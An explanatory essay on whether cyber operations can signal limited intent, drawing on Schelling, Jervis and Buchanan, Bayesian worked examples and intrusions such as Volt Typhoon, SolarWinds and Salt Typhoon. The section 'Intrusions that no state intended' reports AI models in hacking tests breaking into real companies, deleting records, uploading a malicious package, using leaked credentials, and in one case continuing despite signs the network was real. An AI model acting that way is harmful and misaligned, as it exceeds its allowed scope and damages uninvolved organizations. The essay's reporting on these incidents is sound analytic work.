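# Can Cyber Operations Convey Limited Intent to Their Targets?

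## What would it take for a cyber operation to convey limited intent?

A cyber operation is any action a state takes inside or against another state's computer systems, whether to spy or to cause damage. Most involve an intrusion, which is unauthorized access to a network, and many only steal information. Operations that disrupt, damage or destroy something are called cyber attacks. States have used them to wipe office computers, cut off electricity and break industrial machinery.

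A state that carries out a cyber operation has limited intent if it aims to achieve one bounded effect, such as delaying a rival's weapons program, without going on to wider attack, war or the overthrow of the target. The target's response depends on whether it recognizes that aim. A government that believes the damage is the whole attack can accept it without retaliating. If it believes more attacks will follow, it may retaliate at once, and the exchange may then escalate, meaning that it grows in intensity or scope past a threshold that at least one side considers important.

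Some scholars doubt that a cyber operation can convey limited intent, partly because the target can see so little. Benjamin Brake's Council on Foreign Relations memorandum, *Strategic Risks of Ambiguity in Cyberspace* (2015), warned that officials who find hostile code on a sensitive system may not know whether it is there for espionage or for a later attack. Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, and the political scientist Robert Jervis add, in a chapter of Chesney, Shires and Smeets's *Cyberspace and Instability* (2023), that networks are so complex that an attack can set off failures even experts do not foresee. They expect the danger to be greatest in an acute crisis, when each side has reasons to strike early and fewer reasons to tolerate an attack. Michael Fischerkeller, in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* (2022),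 warns that an operation meant as a way out of a crisis could make the crisis worse.

Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, takes the opposing view that choosing a cyber operation over a bomb is itself a sign of restraint. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis* (2024), she argues that cyber operations work poorly as threats but well as reassurance, partly for the same reasons. They do less harm than bombs and do not kill directly, and their secrecy lets the target's leaders hold back without facing public demands for revenge. The record partly supports her. Despite their worries about crises, Healey and Jervis found no case of a state answering another state's cyber attack with armed force. But a target that never noticed the attack, or thought it trivial, would not have retaliated either, so the absence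 of escalation does not show that the target received any message.

The dispute now matters for AI data centers because of proposals for deterrence through mutual assured AI malfunction. Under these proposals, states would threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project aimed at dominance, with cyber attacks as a mild early step. How mild such an attack turns out to be depends partly on whether the state that loses a data center can tell that the attacker intends to stop there.

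### The stages of a cyber operation

An operation begins when an intruder gains access through a stolen password, a fraudulent email, an unpatched software flaw or a tampered update from a supplier. The target usually sees nothing, or only one login among the thousands it records that day.

Reconnaissance comes next and can take months. The intruder maps the network, reads internal documents and looks for the machines that control whatever it may want to affect. This leaves traces, but they often resemble a system administrator's routine work, and the target has to be looking for them to notice them.

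The intruder then leaves an implant, a piece of code that keeps the way in open or waits for a command. An implant may be used only for spying, or it may be part of attack preparation, which means gaining access to a network and studying it in order to attack it later. (The US military term is operational preparation of the environment.) Healey and Jervis note that states place implants in adversary systems well before any hostilities. They do this, Lonergan explains, because reaching an important military target takes long preparation and access can disappear without warning, so a president who asks for a cyber option during a crisis can have only what the military has already prepared. The target still sees nothing unless it searches.

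The effect, such as files vanishing or a turbine stopping, is the first stage that the target is bound to notice. But the target sees it at first as a failure, and may spend days or weeks looking for a fault in the equipment before anyone suspects an attack.

A target can discover an intrusion before the operation takes effect, long afterward, or never. Brake notes that governments search their networks harder when tensions rise, so during a crisis they may find an implant that a rival placed years earlier for spying. Because of the timing, they may take it for a sign of imminent attack, even though the intruder intended no such signal.

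The last stage is clean-up, which both sides carry out. The intruder may delete logs and withdraw its tools, while the target hunts for remaining implants and rebuilds its machines. An attacker with limited aims that withdraws quietly also removes the evidence of its own restraint, because the target cannot easily tell whether the intruder has left or is hiding better.

### How conduct conveys a limit

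A signal is an action or statement meant to change what another party believes about the sender's aims or resolve. The theory of how rivals signal limits predates computer networks. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) started with the problem that a limited war requires limits that both sides recognize, when they can hardly negotiate. They must find those limits through tacit bargaining, reaching an understanding through conduct rather than words.

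Schelling, an economist, tested the idea on a small and, as he admitted, unscientific sample. In one puzzle, participants playing opposing commanders had to choose the same boundary on a map without communicating. Of the 22 who played one of the commanders, 14 drew the line exactly along a river on the map. Fifteen participants who ignored the river drew 14 different lines. People could apparently coordinate if the situation offered a landmark that each expected the other to pick.

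From this he concluded that a tacit limit has to differ in kind from the alternatives, because a difference of degree gives nobody a reason to stop at one point and not the next. In the Second World War the armies kept to "no gas". A limit of "some gas" would have left open how much, where and against whom. By the same reasoning, he warned that a state can show it means to stay out of a ground war by sending no ground forces, but once it has sent some, it is much harder to convey a persuasive limit on how many more will follow. An intruder already inside a rival's network has the same difficulty in conveying a limit on what it will do next.

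Schelling's landmarks explain how a target could understand a proposed limit, but not why it should believe one. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* summarizes a distinction that Jervis drew in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) between signals that honest senders and liars can both easily send and indices, which are behavior that is hard to fake because it demands too much of the actor or is too much a part of what the actor is. A private assurance that an attack is over is an easily sent signal. Attack code that can act on only one model of machine comes closer to an index, if the target's engineers have a complete copy to analyze.

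Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by spending money up front, as when they mobilize troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment before a domestic audience that will punish them for breaking it. In his model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, although this created a greater risk of war, and they never bluffed with either kind of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilization both sinks costs and ties hands, because the money can't be recovered and the mobilized army is more likely to win. When the model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible.

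Neither mechanism works well for a covert intrusion. The sender may have spent years and a lot of money on it, but the target sees little of the expense, and no domestic audience is watching to punish a leader who fails to follow through.

What makes any signal informative is the difference between the senders who would choose it and those who would not. A target's belief about an attacker ought to change according to Bayes's rule:

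odds of limited aims after the attack = odds before × (chance that an attacker with limited aims would act this way ÷ chance that an attacker with wider aims would act this way)

A small attack is weak evidence of limited aims on its own, since a state planning a long campaign may also have good reasons to start small. Suppose the target initially thinks limited and wider aims are equally likely, and an attacker with limited aims would make a small attack nine times in ten. If an attacker with wider aims would do so eight times in ten, seeing a small attack raises the target's confidence that the aims are limited only from 50 percent to about 53 percent. If an attacker with wider aims would do so just one time in ten, that confidence rises to 90 percent. A costly signal is one that a sender with different aims would be less likely to send, because it would lose or risk too much by doing so.

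### Resolve and restraint

Most of this theory was developed for signals of resolve, in which the sender conveys that it will do more if the target persists. To convey limited intent, the sender has to signal restraint, meaning that it will do no more than this. Coercion often requires both. In one of the two-player games in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a player gets the result he wants only by committing both to hurt the other player for defying him and to hold back if the other complies. The threat alone fails because the other player expects to be hurt whether or not he complies.

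The same evidence can support a threat of further harm and undermine a message of limited intent. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long extracts from *Arms and Influence* (1966), in which Schelling wrote that coercion depends more on the harm still to come than on the damage already done, so the coercer must keep an impressive capacity for damage in reserve. That reserve is also the target's best reason to doubt that the attacker has finished.

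An attacker that has disabled one power station and holds implants in ten more could reveal those implants. The target would then believe that worse may follow, but it would also learn that the attacker had prepared for a much larger attack, and it would start removing the implants. Lonergan makes the general point that revealing a cyber capability can make it useless. The attacker could instead give the target a list of the ten stations and withdraw from them. That would be good evidence of restraint, because an attacker with wider plans would hate to lose that access, but it would leave the attacker with nothing to threaten with. Most likely the attacker says nothing and keeps its access, which conveys neither a threat nor restraint. If the target then finds the implants a month later, it will lose whatever reassurance it had taken from the small attack.

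Lonergan's way around this is to show resolve with visible air strikes on a rival's proxies and restraint with a quieter cyber attack on the rival itself. The cyber attack then has to reassure the rival but not frighten it. However, cyber forces lack one means of reassurance that ordinary forces have, which is standing down visibly. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union could see US forces on high alert, so lowering the alert was a clear sign that tension was easing. Most cyber capabilities need no visible mobilization, so a rival can't see when a state stands them down.

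### Four tests

For a cyber operation to convey limited intent by itself, four things have to be true:

1. The target notices the act.
2. The target knows who did it.
3. The target sees where the act stops.
4. The target believes that the attacker will stop there.

In *Deterrence and Perception*, an article from the early 1980s, Jervis treated the need for an act to be perceived as too obvious to discuss. It is obvious for bombs, because nobody mistakes an air strike on a building for a software fault. The aircraft come from somewhere, and the government that sent them usually admits it. By morning, photographs show one ruined building with its neighbors still standing, which is the kind of clear boundary Schelling wanted.

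The fourth test is harder, even for an air strike. Schelling's example was the US reprisal against North Vietnam in 1964, after a reported attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. President Lyndon Johnson went on television while the raid was under way to call the response "limited and fitting" and say that the United States sought no wider war. Schelling thought the raid suited the occasion. But within a year, the United States began a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam. North Vietnam could see that the first raid was limited, but would have been wrong to rely on that limit lasting. It would therefore be unfair to fault cyber operations for failing to guarantee future restraint, since no air raid guarantees it either.

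A covert intrusion may fail to convey limited intent because the target doesn't notice it or mistakes it for a breakdown. Brake adds that the rival's network operators may notice it while the leaders who decide on war and peace never hear of it. Attribution, or establishing who carried out an operation, can be slow and leave room for doubt, and the public may press for a response before it is complete. The attacker can remove that doubt through avowal, an open or private admission of responsibility. But an open admission gives up the secrecy that, according to Lonergan, allows the target's leaders to choose not to respond.

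An intrusion does poorly on the third test because the target cannot easily see where it stops. The target can inspect the machine that failed, but it is harder to inspect the access that made the failure possible or to be sure that the same intruder is absent from the machines that still work. The target therefore has little basis for believing that the intruder will go no further. Differences in kind, such as between copying data and destroying it or between a military network and a hospital's, can mark a limit only if the target can see which side the intruder kept to. An attacker can address the first two tests by causing a conspicuous effect and admitting to it, but the admission does not reveal what else the attacker has left in the network.

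## Why does an intrusion made for spying or defense look like preparation for attack?

Brake described how hard it is to tell a spy's code from an attacker's, and the same difficulty arises when a state breaks into a rival's network only to protect itself. Buchanan (2017), in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, treats this as a new form of the security dilemma, an old problem in international relations in which a state that arms itself out of fear leads its neighbors to fear it and arm in turn. In the cyber version, a state's defensive intrusions threaten the state whose network it has entered, which then responds in kind.

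### Why both attackers and defenders break in early

A cyber attack meant to cause precise damage needs the long preparation that Lonergan described, because the code has to fit the network it will hit, whereas a state can build and test a missile at home and decide years later where to aim it. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, point out that the code that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges could not have damaged North Korea's. Iranian hackers spent months inside the networks of the oil company Saudi Aramco and the Sands casino company before attacking them. Cruder attacks, such as flooding a bank's website with traffic, need no such access but do little lasting harm. A state may therefore break in during peacetime only to keep the option of a precise attack, with no plan to carry one out.

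Defenders also break into rivals' computers, because reading a rival's hacking tools and target lists there lets them block an operation before it arrives. Buchanan documents a case from files that Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The NSA's network defenders were trying to stop a group of Chinese hackers that the agency code-named BYZANTINE CANDOR, and they asked the agency's own hackers for help. The NSA hackers first broke into the intermediate machines the Chinese operators worked through and watched them from there. They then broke into five of the computers from which the Chinese launched their operations.

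They obtained the source code of new tools and information on future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. The NSA could feed this information into an automated system guarding US networks, which could block an incoming intrusion, slow it down or make it appear to have succeeded. According to Buchanan, NSA defenders anticipated and stopped one attempt against four of the highest-ranking US military leaders.

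The case is good evidence that states hack for defense. But if the Chinese operators had found the intruder on those five computers, they would have seen little to show that its purpose was defensive. The NSA also did not entirely separate defense from offense, since its possible responses to a threat included delivering malicious code of its own.

Buchanan concludes that any intrusion into an important network is threatening, whatever the motive. He notes that the hackers who wiped computers at Aramco, Sony and Sands needed no more access than a defensive intruder does. But governments all spy and expect others to, so discovering an intrusion need not cause alarm. He expects the reaction to depend on how far the target trusts the intruding government, how much the network matters and how threatening the target finds hacking in general. When trust is low and the network is very important,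 mistaking an attacker for a spy looks more dangerous than the reverse, so the target has reason to assume that the intruder is preparing an attack.

### What a discovery could lead to in a crisis

Buchanan and Cunningham, a political scientist who studies China, applied this reasoning to a future crisis between the United States and China, such as one over Taiwan. Suppose one side searches its networks more closely than usual and finds an intrusion by the other in a system its armed forces would need in a war.

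The target of an intrusion would face three obstacles in reading the intruder's intent. First, espionage and attack preparation look alike. Investigators may have clues, such as an intrusion that began just before a crisis, an intruder who made little effort to hide, or a burst of communication with an implant. But ordinary spying can produce the same burst, and an attack can come without one. Second, the intruder has a reason to stay silent, since it could lose its access by disclosing the intrusion. Third, even if the intruder promised not to attack, the target could hardly rely on the promise, since the intruder could use the same access for a different purpose the next day. Some evidence suggests that the operation behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout began as espionage and only later became an attack.

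Whether the target then uses force, by which Buchanan and Cunningham mean either a cyber attack or a conventional one, depends on how serious it thinks the threat is and on its other reasons to fight or hold back. They set out four paths:

| Path | How the target sees the intrusion | Other political and military incentives | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent escalation | Serious enough to act on | Not decisive | Uses force |
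| Deliberate escalation | Serious but tolerable | Favor force | Uses force |
| Bluster | Not a serious threat | Not decisive | Holds back |
| Countervailing incentives | Serious | Favor restraint | Holds back |

Escalation is inadvertent when a government does not expect the other side to see its act as crossing a threshold. In this kind of escalation, cyber technology itself causes most of the harm. Buchanan and Cunningham give several reasons why a government that discovers an intrusion might escalate. It may fear losing the network just when it needs it, with no time to remove the intruder and check the machines. It may take the intrusion as confirmation of hostility it already suspects because of the crisis. Surprise can turn to anger, which tends to make people accept more risk, though it can also turn to fear, which tends to make them cautious. And an intrusion that specialists consider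 routine may alarm senior officials, who may be deciding without a specialist in the room.

Intrusions have repeatedly alarmed American officials. In 1998, in the Solar Sunrise episode, intruders got into US military logistics and communications networks during tensions with Iraq. The general in charge of information operations for the Joint Staff worried that disabling one part of the system could disrupt a deployment. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. During Moonlight Maze, a Russian intrusion into unclassified US networks in 1998 and 1999, the deputy defense secretary told Congress's intelligence committees that the country was in the middle of a cyber war. The United States hacked back into Russian computers to learn more, a defensive intrusion of the kind that targets fear. Neither episode led to armed force, but neither took place during a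 confrontation between great powers close to war.

US officials later adopted rules that addressed this danger. In 2012, President Barack Obama signed a classified directive requiring presidential approval for any cyber operation, whether for intelligence collection or attack, that was reasonably likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or serious retaliation. In 2018, the Trump administration gave military commanders more freedom, and US Cyber Command argued that its more active approach would not push adversaries into armed conflict.

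For China, Buchanan and Cunningham had to rely on older and less authoritative texts. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, says that cyber surveillance and cyber attack work on essentially the same principles, so pressing a key can turn one into the other. It also says that cyber reconnaissance is unlikely to set off a crisis or a war, but does not reconcile the two judgments. Buchanan and Cunningham found no sign of Chinese procedures for managing the risk. In 2020, the United States and China had no crisis hotline dedicated to military cyber operations.

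That silence could mean that Chinese strategists overlooked the danger, or that they considered it and judged it small. Buchanan and Cunningham admit that their evidence fits both readings. They lean toward the first, but conclude only that nobody can dismiss the risk. Surveys and war games have mostly found little desire to retaliate, but Buchanan and Cunningham doubt that those results would hold in a military crisis between great powers, which neither country had been through since building its cyber forces.

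### Intrusions into nuclear networks

A mistake would matter most in the systems that support nuclear weapons. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, describes three ways in which a nuclear-armed state could wrongly conclude that its deterrent was under attack:

1. It mistakes espionage for an attack.
2. Malware that an adversary aimed at non-nuclear forces spreads by accident into nuclear-related systems.
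3. It blames its adversary for an intrusion by a third party.

States are tempted to use cyber espionage in a crisis because each side has a purely defensive reason to watch the other's nuclear forces for signs of a launch. Satellites do this without causing the same alarm, since the state being watched usually can't tell whether its camouflage has worked. But a state that finds an implant in its command network knows that at least some of its defenses have failed. Acton adds that even a target certain that the intruder was only collecting data might be afraid, because data on the location of mobile missiles could guide a strike to destroy them.

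Accidental spread is plausible because some states run nuclear and conventional operations over shared equipment. The United States, for instance, has communications and early-warning systems that serve both. An attacker who means to target only conventional forces could therefore reach nuclear forces unintentionally.

Acton gives a real example of the third mistake. Solar Sunrise came to light in 1998 while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, and according to the White House official Richard Clarke, the government assumed that Iraq was responsible. A state that makes the same assumption about a nuclear rival might disperse its missiles, issue threats or, in the extreme case, use nuclear weapons before it loses them. That escalation is hypothetical, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but the case does show officials blaming the adversary they already had in mind when they didn't know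 who was responsible.

### Does the choice of target reveal the purpose?

The location of an intrusion can be a clue to its purpose, since a spy has little use for the controls of a water plant. Buchanan and Cunningham say that industrial control systems are likelier targets for attack preparation than for intelligence gathering, but that this is not always so. Bayes's rule gives an idea of how strong this clue is. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

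Suppose a government starts with a 20 percent estimate that its rival is preparing an attack. It then finds an ordinary intrusion into an office network, which it would expect to see with probability 0.9 if the rival is preparing an attack and 0.8 if not. The new estimate is

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.82, or about 22 percent.

The discovery has hardly changed anything, because a rival that only spies would break in almost as often. Now suppose that the government finds an implant in a water plant's controls instead, and that the probabilities are 0.5 if the rival is preparing an attack and 0.05 if not. The estimate becomes

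(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 ÷ 0.14, or about 71 percent.

The choice of target can reveal a good deal about intent, but mainly when it points to preparation for attack. Both spies and attackers target military command networks, so an intruder there is much weaker evidence of a planned attack than the implant at the water plant. The government's starting estimate also matters. If a crisis has already frightened it, an ordinary office intrusion will do nothing to calm it. Even the implant at the water plant reveals only preparation. The rival may want to shut down one plant for an afternoon or every plant in the country, and it may never act at all.

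Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state, is a real test case. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory with the NSA and the FBI, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. It lists victims mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water, including some on the Pacific island of Guam. The group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years.

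The agencies concluded with high confidence that the intrusions were preparation for disruptive attacks in a major crisis or conflict, and that they did not fit traditional espionage. The agencies based this on both the group's choice of victims and its conduct. After breaking in, the intruders did little except explore the network and renew their stolen passwords. In one network they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. They also tried the manufacturers' default passwords on industrial equipment. In one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved on to a second.

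This supports the view that a target can sometimes tell attack preparation from spying. But most of the intrusions the agencies saw were in office networks, and the agencies had many victims to compare. One water company looking at a single stolen password could not have drawn the same conclusion. The agencies' assessment also came nine months after they first publicly described the group, while a government in a crisis might have only days to make one.

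At a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the intrusions to growing US support for Taiwan, according to a 2025 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. The remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but most of the Americans in the room took them as a tacit admission. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* reports that the remarks startled US officials, who were used to hearing China blame a criminal group. If the Americans understood correctly, the intrusions had become part of a warning, but only once Chinese officials talked about them, more than five years after the oldest footholds were established. Washington could learn from such a warning what might provoke an attack, but not how far the attack would go.

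### Intrusions that no state intended

An intrusion can also happen without anyone meaning to break in. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests of hacking skill. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents involving the company's Claude models. The testers had given each model a fictional scenario and a secret to retrieve from a target machine. They had also told it that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration error.

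The model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. To the victims, these attacks would have looked like the work of a determined human intruder.

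Other companies had similar accidents. In May 2026, Google's Gemini broke into three companies, guessing passwords in one case and using credentials from a public repository in the others (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Here too, the fictional target shared a real company's name, and the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability at another company (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing*). The same outside testing company, Irregular, ran the Google and Meta tests and traced both accidents to the problem that had affected Anthropic, an accidental internet connection. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, had allowed internet access on purpose in tests where agents took harmful action against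 real people and organizations (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*).

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, offers the clearest example of the target's view. In July 2026 it caught an autonomous AI agent in its systems and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified the agent as its own five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and that the models had been looking for answers to a test.

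Five days is quick for attribution, but it depended on the owner noticing and coming forward. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, and the company did not discover it until August. If a government had asked in between whether Anthropic was responsible, the company could have sincerely but wrongly denied it.

Such accidents make the choice of target weaker evidence of attack preparation. In the illustrative example, the chance of finding an implant in the water plant's controls was 0.05 if the rival was not preparing an attack. If stray agents doubled that to 0.10, the estimate of attack preparation would fall from 71 to about 56 percent. The real effect is probably much smaller for now. The victims in the company tests were businesses, not water plants, and an agent that gets in by accident for a day leaves a different trail from a group that renews its passwords for years.

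The accidents also give every government a new excuse. A government that planned an intrusion could blame a runaway test as easily as one that didn't, so the claim alone is weak evidence. Logs would be better evidence, though investigators can misread them too. In July Anthropic, which had its models' transcripts, said the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they mistook them for simulated ones. By September it had revised that judgment. When its researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the network was real, the model largely carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A foreign government would have to judge a rival's explanation without those transcripts unless the rival handed them over.

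## Why can the target not tell how far an intruder has got?

A government that knows who broke into its networks, and has correctly guessed why, still has to find out how far the intruder has got. Otherwise it can't tell whether the attacker has kept to a limit, however sincere the attacker is.

### Why finding one implant does not rule out others

Investigators reconstruct an intrusion mostly from logs, the records that machines keep of events such as logins and opened files. Many organizations keep logs for only 90 days. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026*, an introduction to the yearly findings of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, that this is too short to catch patient intruders. Mandiant's full *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, stayed for 393 days on average. A victim with 90 days of logs would have no record of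 roughly the first 300 days of such a stay, including the break-in. Some intruders also erase logs or disguise the changes they make to files.

Even complete logs can mislead an investigator. An intruder with a stolen password logs in as the employee it belongs to, and the entry looks like any other. To detect the intrusion, the investigator has to notice a login at a strange hour or from an unfamiliar location, or the opening of a file that the employee had no reason to open.

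Intruders also prepare several ways back in. The longer they have a foothold, the more of these they can create, Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, explained in CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose an intruder has left three implants of different kinds, and a search has a 60 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Then:

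chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent

chance of finding all three = 0.6³, or about 22 percent

The defenders will almost certainly discover the intrusion but will probably miss part of it. They are more likely to find the rest if the implants resemble one another, because once they find one, they know what to look for. A careful intruder therefore has a reason to vary the implants.

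Security software usually relies on a computer's operating system to learn which files and programs are present, so it can miss an intruder who controls something beneath the operating system. Mandiant describes intruders who attack the hypervisor, the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. They can then copy a virtual computer's entire disk without logging in to it. Other intruders put malware on routers and similar network devices, which often can't run security software at all. One such program, BRICKSTORM, routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up on these devices.

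The intrusion may also have started at a supplier, whose network the target has no right to search. Customers install a supplier's updates because they trust the supplier, and an update that carries an implant arrives with the supplier's genuine signature.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the extreme case in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He altered a compiler, the program that translates programmers' source code into the machine code a computer runs. Whenever the altered compiler translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account.

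Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this first alteration. Thompson therefore made a second, which caused the compiler to insert both alterations whenever it translated a new copy of itself. He could then delete both from the source code, and an inspector could read every line of the compiler's and login program's source code and find nothing wrong. Rebuilding both programs from clean source code would not help, because the defender would have to use the altered compiler to do it.

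Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people who run code they did not write, and that tampering gets harder to detect the closer it lies to the hardware. An annotated copy of Thompson's lecture points to a partial countermeasure from the computer scientist David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation. The defender translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to translate the same source code again, and compares the outcome with the suspect compiler. A mismatch reveals tampering, but the defender still has to trust that the second compiler is free of the same trick.

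Few intruders need to go this far. In CyberScoop's *FBI: Threats from Salt Typhoon are 'still very much ongoing'* (2026), the FBI official Michael Machtinger says that most foreign intelligence services still get in through basic weaknesses. But a target that suspects a capable state can't rule out such tampering by searching harder with the same tools.

### What three large investigations left unknown

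SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold network-management software called Orion. In 2020 Russian intelligence hackers used Orion updates to distribute a backdoor. The security firm CrowdStrike later found the tool that had inserted it. The tool waited until SolarWinds' machines began compiling Orion, swapped in an altered source file and then restored the original. As in Thompson's scheme, nobody would have found the backdoor by reading the stored source code.

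About 18,000 organizations received the tainted update. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response, said that the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, fewer than one organization for every 150 recipients. Every other recipient had to work out whether the intruders had ignored it or it had failed to detect them. The campaign also reached organizations that had not received the update. Brandon Wales, then acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told the Wall Street Journal that about 30 percent of the known victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds.

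The intruders had been very selective, probably to reach the most valuable targets without attracting attention. The White House gave this selectivity little weight when it announced sanctions on Russia in April 2021. It cited the ability to spy on or disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems, which was the number the intruders could have reached.

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, entered US telephone networks to collect call records and intelligence on senior officials. US agencies began investigating in late spring 2024. That December, Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reported that officials still did not know the intrusion's full scope. Cybersecurity Dive quoted Jeff Greene of CISA as saying officials could not be certain the intruders were gone "because we still don't know the scope of what they're doing". A later Cybersecurity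 Dive article reported that the campaign had reached at least nine telecom companies and run for up to two years.

By 2025 industry representatives were saying that the companies had removed the intruders. But Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025) reports that Leatherman had no sign that they were completely gone from some networks, and that companies that thought they had contained them were watching for them to resurface. Later that year he told CyberScoop that the intruders were "largely contained" and "dormant", which implies that they were still inside the networks.

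Eviction is so hard partly because US telecom networks mix old and new equipment that has many weaknesses, so intruders who lose one route can often take another, as CyberScoop explained. They can also rebuild outside the victim's network, as Volt Typhoon did after a US crackdown (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*).

The dispute over Salt Typhoon continued into 2026. In Cantwell (2025), *Senator Cantwell Opening Statement and Q&A*, the senator said that AT&T and Verizon claimed to have contained the attack but that the FBI could not predict a "full eviction". In a letter the following February, Cantwell (2026) complained that both companies had refused to give Congress Mandiant's assessments of their security, and cited reports that the intruders were probably still inside. Outsiders can't tell whether the assessments support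 the companies' claims.

That same month, Machtinger called the threat from the group "still very, very much ongoing" and estimated that its intrusions had affected more than 80 countries. This assessment covered the group as a whole, so it does not establish that the intruders remained in any particular network. In August, a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecom firms still had equipment and network connections in the United States. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. The firm may have helped, or the traffic may only have passed through its network.

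The theft of a Microsoft signing key shows how little even a well-equipped company may learn about an intrusion. Microsoft's systems use such keys to confirm a user's identity. Storm-0558, a Chinese-linked espionage group, obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to forge proof of a legitimate user's identity. A separate software flaw allowed the key to open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations.

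In June 2023, the State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed, through a detection rule its staff had written for a log that only customers with a premium license could see. State first identified six affected accounts, then six more, and found another only after analyzing a seized server. Microsoft eventually counted 22 affected organizations and 503 related personal accounts worldwide.

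The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that, nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The board was a panel of officials and private experts that examined major incidents for the US government. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 it said publicly that the key had most probably leaked through a crash dump, a file saved when a computer fails. Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing the key, and it corrected the statement the following March.

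The board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys, and it could not be sure when the email intrusion began. Microsoft had given the date as May 15, but the logs normally went back only 30 days, so the intrusion could have started earlier. Microsoft did have good evidence that canceling the key had worked, because the intruders almost immediately began using fraudulent emails to try to get back into the same mailboxes, which they would hardly have needed to do if the key still worked. But this could not show that the group held no keys to anything else.

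### What detection times measure

Mandiant also publishes the median dwell time, the typical number of days an intruder spends inside a network before being detected. In its 2025 investigations, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For cyber espionage it was 122 days. The overall median is shorter partly because many criminals want their victims to know about them. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock data and demand payment, the attackers notified the victim 44 percent of the time.

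These figures cover only intrusions that Mandiant investigated, so they exclude any that nobody has found. Suppose there were 100 intrusions and victims have found 60, half of those within 14 days. If the other 40 all last longer than those 60, the median for all 100 is roughly the length of the 50th-shortest intrusion, which could be many months. If victims have found fewer than half of the 100, nobody can calculate the median yet. The published figure can also rise when defenders improve, because each long-hidden intruder they find adds a long stay to the data. Mandiant attributes the latest increase largely to espionage and to North Koreans who obtained remote IT jobs under false pretenses.

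### What an attacker that stops can prove

An attacker that disables one system and holds no others has almost nothing to show for its restraint. It can do nothing further, but an attacker with 20 more implants could do nothing further for months. It can also invite the target to search. Suppose the target thinks it 80 percent likely that the attacker has one implant elsewhere, and its search would find such an implant 60 percent of the time. If it finds nothing, its estimate falls to

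(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1), or about 62 percent.

The search has provided some reassurance, but the target still thinks that a hidden implant is more likely than not.

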